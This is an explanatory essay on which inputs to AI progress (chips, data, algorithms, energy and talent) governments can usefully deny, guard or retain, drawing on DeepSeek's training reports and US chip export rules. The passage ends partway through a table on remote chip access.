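# Compute, data, algorithms, energy and talent: which inputs to AI progress are most worth protecting

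## The five inputs and three ways to protect them

Building an advanced AI system takes five inputs: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and skilled people. Governments and companies try to keep some of these from their rivals. The United States requires licences to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, AI companies restrict who can see their methods and finished models, and a state that fears losing an expert can forbid that person to leave the country (an *exit ban*). Each measure has drawbacks, such as lost sales, slower research or people choosing to work elsewhere, and officials and researchers disagree about which inputs are worth protecting despite them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and China, which both protect their own inputs and try to obtain each other's.

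### One training run

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because the Chinese company that built it, DeepSeek, has described its work in unusual detail. V3 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and, after further training, can answer questions and write code. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and described how it built the model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

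DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, made the H800 for Chinese customers, adapting its H100 to stay within the US export limits of the time. The full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 57 days with every chip busy. This input, *compute*, is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. An *advanced AI chip* is one powerful enough to fall under the export rules.

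The data came to 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Text on that scale gives a model its general knowledge. Later stages of training need smaller, more carefully made datasets. *The Weakest Link*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes millions of curated examples that teach a model to follow instructions, and millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments, that teach it to reason. DeepSeek used only 5,000 of its GPU-hours on those later stages.

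Algorithms are the procedures that chips follow to turn data into a model. DeepSeek built V3 as a "mixture of experts", in which a routing step sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for any given token. DeepSeek's engineers also did much of the arithmetic with short 8-bit numbers and scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. An *algorithmic insight* is knowledge of a method like these, which gets more capability from the same compute and data. Such insights increase *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute with the same chips.

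*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives training figures for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as V3, and needed about 6 million GPU-hours on newer H200 chips, more than twice DeepSeek's total. Unlike V3, Apertus uses all 70 billion of its parameters on every token, which would by itself account for most of the gap.

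Energy hardly figures in DeepSeek's account because, by a rough calculation, training V3 used little of it. The Alexander Hamilton Society, a US foreign-policy organisation, puts the power draw of a modern AI processor at 700 to 1,200 watts. At 700 watts, which suits the H800, V3's 2,048 chips drew about 1.4 megawatts, and the run used about 2 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt powers roughly a million American homes. On that scale, V3's processors drew as much power as 1,400 homes for two months.

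DeepSeek's low training cost also depended on talent. The company put the cost of the run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and trial experiments. Much of what made the run cheap came from that earlier work, in which staff had tested two of V3's main design features on the previous model, V2. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that talent was DeepSeek's main advantage, since neither its compute nor its datasets were exceptional. That is plausible but hard to test, because good engineers also improve the other inputs by finding better algorithms and wasting less compute. Part of what they know is *tacit knowledge*, know-how from experience that nobody has fully written down, so others can't learn it from a technical report.

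### From three inputs to five

The standard list used to have only three inputs. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, writing for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised modern AI for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power, algorithms and data the *AI triad*. His example was GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI had trained that year. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them, devised an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters, and ran it for days on high-performance computers.

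People do everything in that example, yet the triad doesn't count them, or the electricity, as separate inputs. This is reasonable in a description of how machine learning works, but less helpful to a government that wants to know what its developers could run short of. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) still organises its advice on building local AI industries around the triad.

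Energy joined the list mainly because of the scale of AI computing. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and by November 2026 the largest known AI data centre had the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. The biggest sites now approach a gigawatt. A developer that needs 1.4 megawatts can simply buy the electricity, but for a gigawatt somebody has to find a power station and a grid connection. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment counted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States, but called the lead fragile, partly because of grid capacity and permitting rules.

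Buchanan's own list also grew after four years in the Biden White House. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), written with a former colleague, argues that further progress depends on energy, a supply of international talent and defence against foreign espionage, which only government can provide or make easier to get. The article cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028. Buchanan advises Anthropic, as the article discloses, and companies that want power plants have a reason to estimate high. Buchanan and Collins also argue that AI progress depends as much on able people as on technology and computing power.

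ARI argues for the longer list more bluntly, saying that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input". Chips can't run without power, and models can't be trained without data. This is a fair warning against attending to compute alone, but it goes too far if taken literally, because the inputs can partly substitute for one another. DeepSeek's engineers made up for some missing compute with better algorithms, and a developer with plentiful electricity can use less efficient chips. A rival who loses one input may therefore rely more on the others.

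### The trained model as a product

A training run produces a file of *model weights*, the numbers that the model learned. Whoever copies the file can run the model without having gathered the data, worked out the methods or paid for the chips that trained it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. DeepSeek put them online for anyone to download, but most leading American developers keep theirs secret. Buchanan and Collins think Chinese spies have good reason to concentrate on those secret weights, because a thief avoids the cost of training and saves development time.

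A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without access to the file by using *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable model.

How much a copied model is worth depends on what else its new owner lacks. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes two possible worlds. In one, catching up is easy because espionage, leaked weights or distillation spread each breakthrough quickly. In the other, it is hard because frontier capability depends on the whole stack of hardware, expertise, data and talent. The actual situation looks like a mixture of the two. Stolen weights give a rival one finished model, which starts to become outdated as soon as its developers train the next. The rival still needs chips and electricity to serve millions of users, and staff who can build a successor. But a government that spends heavily to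 keep chips from a rival gains less from doing so if the rival can steal the models those chips were used to train.

### Denying, guarding and retaining

"Protecting" a chip, a secret and a researcher are different jobs, and arguments about AI policy often run them together.

The way to protect chips is *denying*, which means stopping a rival from buying something it can't easily make. Few companies can produce the best chips, and because a chip is a physical object, a buyer can't copy it the way a thief copies a file. Economists would call chips fairly *excludable*, meaning that others can in practice be kept from using them. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes compute as one of the few AI inputs that are both scarce and open to supply-chain controls. However, smugglers get around bans by moving chips across borders, and a developer can avoid importing chips through *remote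 access*, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network.

A buyer can also switch suppliers, though this can be slow and expensive. DeepSeek's next major model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters in its larger version and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its developers judged from reasoning tests that it trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, acknowledged that its chips were used in the training, although Quartz (2026) reported that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown. By November 2026 DeepSeek reportedly intended to train its successor, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V4*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, blames the effort to show that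 Chinese chips work for a loss of money and staff, and probably for a failed training run that delayed V4 by months. Buchanan, who helped to design the American chip controls, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that even the best defence of a lead in compute is that it "buys us time".

Algorithmic insights and model weights need *guarding*. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and no court order can make a competitor forget a method. The usual tools are access limits, computer security, staff vetting and confidentiality contracts. These have to prevent leaks, because the owner can do little afterwards.

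People need *retaining*, because they can leave. Pay, interesting work, enough compute to try out ideas, and a secure right to stay in the country all help. DeepSeek published its methods and released its weights, so it had less to guard, but it still lost staff. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept the company on pure research, built no business that earned serious revenue, and "bled talent" until DeepSeek lost its lead over other Chinese developers.

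A measure that suits one of these jobs can fail badly at another. Denial works for chips, because each one Washington keeps from China reduces China's supply, but refusing a visa to a Chinese researcher may add to China's talent. Buchanan and Collins criticize the Trump administration's treatment of foreign students and its $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, because some people who would have stayed could now go to China. Guarding can also work against retention. A laboratory that splits its staff into sealed teams and searches their devices will leak less, but some of its researchers will prefer to work elsewhere. An exit ban keeps a person in the country but can't make that person work well, and it gives experts abroad a reason not to come. A generous salary may keep a scientist for years, but it doesn't secure a server with weak passwords.

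Data and energy fit the scheme less neatly. Any developer can collect text from the open web, so there is little to protect in it, but a company's private records need guarding much as weights do. Energy can't leak to a rival or be stolen by one. A government could deny a rival some power-generating equipment, but China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Buchanan and Collins. Washington's task on energy is therefore mostly to build more capacity.

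### The basics of export law

Denial works mainly through *export controls*, legal requirements to get a government licence before sending a listed good, software or technology to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 empowers the president to regulate exports and directs him to do so primarily through the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations and issues the licences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, summarises this system in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), no agency other than BIS may decide whether an item falls under the Export Administration Regulations or what licence it needs.

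A *controlled item* is anything on the Commerce Control List. It may be an object, such as a chip above a set performance, software, or "technology", which in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Whether a sale requires a licence depends on the item, the destination, the purpose and the *end user*, the person or organisation abroad that finally receives and uses the item. The same chip can need a licence for a data centre in Shanghai and none for one in Amsterdam. The rules still apply after the item leaves the United States, so they also cover a resale from a third country to China. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as an export to that person's country (a *deemed export*).

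According to American Action Forum, successive administrations since 2022 have extended the AI controls from chips to chipmaking machines and, in 2026, to foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. But officials do not always enforce the regulations. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce it, though GAO found that the rule was still in the regulations a year later.

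Almost all published technology and software is exempt from export controls. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the current text of the regulation, excludes unclassified technology and software once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on an open website is enough, as is presenting them at a conference that the interested public can attend or submitting a manuscript to a journal in the hope of publication. The exceptions are narrow and cover certain encryption software and files that let a machine produce a gun. A separate provision exempts the results of fundamental research. These exemptions make practical sense because a licence can't keep from China what anyone there can download, and requiring permission to publish would also conflict with the American constitutional protection of speech.

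This exclusion matters a great deal for AI because export law can protect model weights and training methods only while their owners keep them secret. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the software. If an American company released its weights on similar terms, export law would normally no longer cover them. The same is true of a new training method once a researcher posts it.

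China also controls exports. According to ARI, its government requires approval before anyone sends abroad datasets that bear on national security, the economy or public health. Its export licensing for rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, is powerful because Chinese plants processed 99 percent of the world's heavy rare earths in 2023. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that Washington must now prepare for a world in which other powers hold chokepoints too.

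## What makes an input worth protecting

China can use rare earths as leverage because manufacturers elsewhere need the metals, have few other places to refine them and would take years to build enough plants of their own. An AI input is worth keeping from a rival for much the same reasons. Five tests help to compare the inputs:

1. Dependence: how much does AI progress depend on the input?
2. Scarcity: does the rival lack it?
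3. Excludability: can its owner in practice keep the rival from using it?
4. Replacement time: how long would the rival need to make its own, find a substitute or discover the same thing independently?
5. Cost: what does the protector give up?

An input is hardly worth withholding unless it passes all three tests of dependence, scarcity and excludability. Electricity, for instance, fails the scarcity test because China has plenty of it, and ordinary web text isn't scarce either. If an input passes all three, a government must still judge whether the delay justifies the drawbacks of protecting it. The value of a six-month delay depends on what the government thinks could happen in those six months.

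The scarcity test works less well for people, because retaining them can be worthwhile even when the rival isn't short of them. When a researcher moves to Beijing, an American laboratory loses that person's work, and the loss is the same even if China already has thousands of good researchers. By contrast, an American company that sells a chip to China can make another for an American customer, at least if the factories have spare capacity.

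American export law contains versions of most of these tests. Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department must have a process for judging whether a foreign item matches a controlled American one in quality, and whether enough of it is available to make the control ineffective. For emerging technologies, officials must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* assesses these technologies' maturity, supply chains and availability abroad, as well as American leadership in them. None of these lists includes replacement time, which is a real gap because a chip that China will be able to make in eighteen months calls for a different policy from one it won't be able to make for ten years.

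An older report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), set a stricter test. It advised against any restriction on university research unless the technology met every criterion on a list, the first of which concerned how rapidly the technology was developing.

### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

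Compute is detectable because frontier AI needs thousands of chips in large buildings with heavy power connections. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling and networking, and today's largest sites are far bigger. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing.

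Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. Two users also can't use the same computing power at the same time. A hacker who breaks into a data centre can run programs there only until the owner notices and shuts them out.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure their speed and memory, which lets them write a rule with a numerical threshold. No similar measure works for talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

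Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate four inputs, and the trained model that comes out of them, on each property:

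| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These marks are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't cover energy. Algorithms get a low mark for how easily others can be excluded from using them, but that mark covers both published methods and secret ones, which a company can still guard. Sastry and colleagues expected frontier developers to share less about their methods, which would make secret methods more common.

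The four properties cover only part of what the five tests cover. Excludability appears in both. Detectability and quantifiability make exclusion enforceable, since an official can't stop a shipment without finding it or set a limit on something nobody can measure. A concentrated supply chain matters for scarcity and replacement time, because a rival that loses its supplier has few others to turn to and would need years to build a substitute. It also makes enforcement easier, with fewer companies to supervise. But when those companies are Dutch and Taiwanese, Washington needs other governments to cooperate.

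None of the properties shows that AI progress depends on compute, so Sastry and colleagues argue that point separately. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, and performance improved fairly predictably as compute increased. They admit that focusing on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, biases them towards finding compute important. That bias matters less now than it might have in 2024, because the leading systems still use deep learning. They also warn that governing compute could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets, concentrate power and strengthen incentives to evade the rules.

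Their argument emphasizes detection because they mainly want to supervise AI development for safety. A regulator who wants to inspect a risky training run has to know where it is happening, while a government that only wants its rival to have fewer chips needs less information.

### Can one input make up for another?

How long a rival needs to work around a shortage depends on how the inputs combine. Two simple models give very different answers, and much of the dispute over whether to protect chips or secrets first stems from disagreement over which model is more accurate.

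ARI's warning about weak inputs is based on the *weakest-link model*, in which the scarcest input caps output. Suppose a developer has enough chips for ten units of output but only enough electricity for four, so it produces four. If a rival government takes away half the chips, the developer still has enough for five and keeps producing four. If the developer instead loses a quarter of its electricity, output falls to three.

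In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and that slower step limits how much gets done. Jones adds that damage to a single link can do great harm to the whole. This suggests that a government choosing what to withhold should find its rival's scarcest input and ignore the rest. That requires good information about the rival, and ARI acknowledges that reliable data on China is limited.

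In the *multiplicative model*, effective compute is the measure of what a developer can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the conventional version as C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the compute used for training. A developer that loses half of its chips can make up for the loss by doubling its algorithmic efficiency. A 10 percent cut in either input reduces capability by 10 percent, so neither is ever in surplus. Withholding chips from a rival therefore always does some harm, but the rival can always make up for it with better algorithms.

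### A worked example

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good algorithms. Under the multiplicative model, its algorithms must become ten times as efficient to match what the leader can do today. If their efficiency improves 3-fold a year, this takes about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). At 6-fold a year, it takes about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6).

The same formula gives the time a rival saves by stealing a secret. A method that triples efficiency saves ln 3 / ln 3, or exactly one year, at the slower rate. At the faster rate it saves about seven months, because the rival would have made the same progress sooner on its own.

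| | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make up a 10-fold chip shortage | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Time saved by stealing a method worth a 3-fold gain | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| Time to make up the shortage after the theft | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

Both rates are illustrative. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives published estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the whole chip shortage would be worth less than seven months.

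The example also assumes that the rival's chip supply stays fixed, that the rival finds new methods as quickly as a developer with more chips would, and that each method gives the same proportional gain on a small cluster as on a large one. It measures the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position, but the leader will have advanced by then.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why better algorithms and cheaper chips don't close such a gap by themselves. These improvements have an *access effect*, which makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the improvements also have a *performance effect*, because the developer with the larger budget gets more from them. If the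 rival and the leader both improve their algorithms 3-fold a year, the rival stays 2.1 years behind for as long as the chip ratio lasts.

How much a constant lag matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing there from extra compute. But in a direct contest, such as trading against another model, even a small lead can bring most of the reward.

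Knowing how fast China is adding chips is much more useful than knowing how many it has. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the leader and the rival both add chips at that pace while their algorithms improve 3-fold a year, their effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, and a rival with a tenth of the chips is only one year behind. If only the leader's stock grows, the 10-fold gap in chips becomes 33-fold after a year.

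A method may not work equally well at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By contrast, most of the smaller refinements they tested gave about the same proportional gain at every size. Their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so any conclusion about frontier systems is an extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its main estimate of algorithmic progress on the simpler assumption that gains don't vary with the compute budget, and leaves the alternative to future work.

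If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a rival with few chips gains less from a stolen method. Suppose the method triples efficiency on the leader's cluster but improves it only 1.5-fold on the rival's. If efficiency triples every year, the theft saves the rival a little over four months instead of a year. Chip controls and secrecy would reinforce each other to some extent, because the controls would make each leak less useful.

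### When chips are the weakest link

The weakest-link model gives a very different result. If chips are the rival's scarcest input, its output stays at a tenth of the leader's until it gets more chips, however good its algorithms become, and a stolen method saves it no time. If algorithms are the scarcest input, the stolen method can triple the rival's output at once, provided the rival has enough of everything else, and denying it a few chips has no effect.

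Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of scale dependence that lies between the two models. Capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is compute, so algorithms help only up to the level that the available compute can exploit. A leader with 100 units of compute and algorithms rated at 100 has a capability of 10,000. A rival with the same algorithms and 10 units of compute reaches 100, which is a hundredth of the leader's level rather than a tenth. Better algorithms alone can't raise the rival's capability.

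They offer this as an illustration and add a possible reason for caution about Gundlach's result. Developers may have found methods that suit large clusters simply because their clusters kept growing. A company under export controls has a much stronger incentive to look for methods that work with few chips, so it may find more of them than past results suggest.

Direct evidence on substitution is thin. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines the related question of whether researchers can replace the compute that laboratories use for experiments. It estimates the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, neither input can replace the other, as in the weakest-link model. At 1, the inputs combine multiplicatively, and above 1, substitution is easier still.

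Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make substitution easy, when they measured the compute available for research, but about zero when they counted the experiments near the scale of a frontier model that this compute could support. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both rest on 27 observations and a good deal of guesswork about how much compute went to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 for labour and effective compute, a middle value at which adding more of one input alone helps for a while and then stops helping.

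These figures are about discovering new methods, so they are relevant to the assumption that the rival's algorithms improve as quickly as the leader's. If researchers need large experiments to find new methods, a rival with a tenth of the chips will find them more slowly and need more than 2.1 years. It would also have more reason to steal, since a stolen method would spare it experiments it lacks the chips to run.

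The weakest-link model probably fits the short run better. A finished data centre with no grid connection produces nothing, however talented its engineers are. Over several years, developers can redesign their AI models, write software for different chips or build power stations, so the multiplicative model becomes more realistic. A sudden cut in supply may therefore hurt a rival badly at first and much less later.

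### Lost secrets and lapsed controls

Failing to guard a secret is also harder to reverse than failing to deny a chip. Sastry and colleagues describe the "copy problem": once someone has downloaded a paper, removing it from the website doesn't remove their copy, which they can easily share. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Even if a government promised to delete a model, other states might have no way to check that it had destroyed every copy.

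Chip controls usually fail gradually. If a smuggler gets a thousand chips into China, Chinese developers gain only those chips, and officials can still try to stop the next shipment. Barnett rates the spread of hardware as "difficult" to reverse, which is a little more hopeful, but a government can't easily get back chips already running in another country.

Denial has to continue year after year to keep its effect. If the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 percent of the year-end total is new, ignoring retired chips. A rival cut off from new supplies soon falls behind, but one year of open sales could undo much of the effect, because the chips would keep working for years. The rival also has a strong incentive to develop its own chips, so the same control may delay it less each year while costing just as much in lost sales.

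Secrecy also needs upkeep, because developers keep finding new methods and a spy who stays in place can pass on each one. A single theft gives a rival only a temporary advantage if it would soon have discovered the method anyway. But a government can't take back a training method once a rival has it, while it can tighten chip controls again if it relaxed them for a trade deal that later collapsed. The rival would still have the chips sold in the meantime.

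## Chips: what the export rules restrict and where they leak

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from ASML and a few other suppliers. A packaging plant then joins each chip to stacks of fast memory, and another company builds the result into a server and sells it to a data centre. The US government has considerable power over the few companies that do the early steps, because most of them use American technology or need American customers.

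The United States has much less power at the other end of the supply chain, where servers pass through distributors and cloud companies in many countries. A cloud company may rent the same chips to a different customer every month. American officials began in 2022 by restricting shipments to China of chips and the machines that make them. They have since extended the rules to Chinese-owned companies abroad and, in November 2026, to foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers.

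### The limits of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the original controls on 7 October 2022 and has described their aim as restricting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make its own. The 2022 limit applied to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling to China by slowing the connections between chips, and it made the H800 to do this. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek's engineers worked around its slower links when they trained V3.

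In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a test. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relies mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800, and both the H100 and the H800 were well over it. A second test, of performance per unit of chip area, caught smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

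National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* lists two companion rules from the same month. One updated the controls on chipmaking equipment, and the other added companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, whose members can receive American goods only under licence. BIS also began to consider who owned the buyer, so from November 2023 a company headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips even for a subsidiary in Singapore.

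Nvidia adapted again and designed the H20, a much slower processor with fast memory. In April 2025 the company told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 too, and in July it said officials had promised to grant the licences.

### Chipmaking machines and the allies who sell them

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent ones. The most important tools those factories lack are ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping to China even before 2022. In July 2023 Japan's trade ministry began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. In September the Dutch government did the same for some of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Without these measures, Chinese factories could have replaced some American tools with Dutch or Japanese ones, and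 American suppliers would have lost sales for little benefit.

Chipmaking machines are also harder to smuggle than chips. An extreme ultraviolet machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular service from its maker's engineers, whereas a server fits in a crate.

In December 2024 BIS extended the equipment controls and added *high-bandwidth memory*, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Most of this memory comes from South Korea, but BIS can regulate it through *foreign direct product rules*, which apply American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. BIS added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, according to Friedman and O'Casey's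 *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

A Chinese company can also try to design its own AI chip and order it from a foreign factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging plants to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip, unless BIS has approved the designer or the factory or plant can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways.

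Allied governments don't always want to go as far as Washington. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, in June 2026. But *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) reported continuing tension over the restrictions in the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress. Taiwan was moving closer to the American position that month. *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* (James, 2026) described proposals to let Taiwanese prosecutors treat diverting AI servers to China as a crime. Taiwan's existing restrictions covered only blacklisted Chinese firms.

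### The AI Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024, Chinese companies could get around the controls by using chips in other countries. The Biden administration responded in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It went much further than the earlier rules because it required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and small orders. It also contained the control on model weights.

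The rule sorted countries into three groups. Hogan Lovells (2025) lists 18 favoured destinations, mostly close allies, whose companies could import chips fairly freely. The US refused nearly all exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most countries fell in between, and each had a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, though data-centre operators that met security conditions could get more. These allowances helped enforcement because a cap on Malaysia's imports, for example, would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies to rent or smuggle, without officials having to trace each one.

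It also restricted many countries that had done nothing wrong. Chip companies and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025, the month compliance was due to begin, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. But it didn't formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed some of them. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies during that time.

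Part of that trade was probably legal, since renting chips abroad needed no licence. Chinese companies' purchases through subsidiaries were more doubtful. In May 2026 BIS stated in guidance that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence wherever it is located, and that this had been true since 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) concludes that exporters can't rely on the buyer's location alone. Quartz reported that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Because the guidance added no restriction, its effect depended on whether exporters had misread the existing rule or ignored it.

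### The H200 exception

While the government was deciding what to do about chips abroad, it made direct sales to China easier. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips there with a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which pairs the H100's processor with more and faster memory, qualifies, but the Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful to qualify.

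An exporter still has to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- The sale will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of that product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment.
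- The buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the applicant lists any remote users from China, Russia and five other countries.

The volume limit is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could ask to send China 500,000, enough for more than 240 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. The supply condition may limit sales more, because when American companies are waiting for chips, an exporter would struggle to certify that a Chinese order won't delay theirs.

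The exception covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants the same H200s in another country, so a Chinese developer could have a better chance of getting them for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur. This has some logic, since chips that leave directly from the United States go through the testing and screening. But it makes little sense as a way of limiting China's computing power, because the developer can use the chips equally well in either place.

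### Owning chips and renting them

A Chinese developer can get computing power by owning chips, renting them, or paying for the output of a model that another company runs. An owner keeps the chips for years and can resell them or hand them to the military. A renter can run the same calculations but depends on the data centre, which can end the contract. A customer who only buys a model's output can't normally train a new model on the provider's chips, although the output may be useful for distillation.

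Export law was slow to restrict renting chips through the cloud because no chip crosses a border when a customer logs in. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which put cloud computing outside the export regulations and which BIS confirmed in 2014. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips that they were barred from buying.

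| | Chinese firm buys chips for use in China | Chinese-owned firm buys chips abroad | Chinese firm rents chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence above the limit | Not covered | Not covered |
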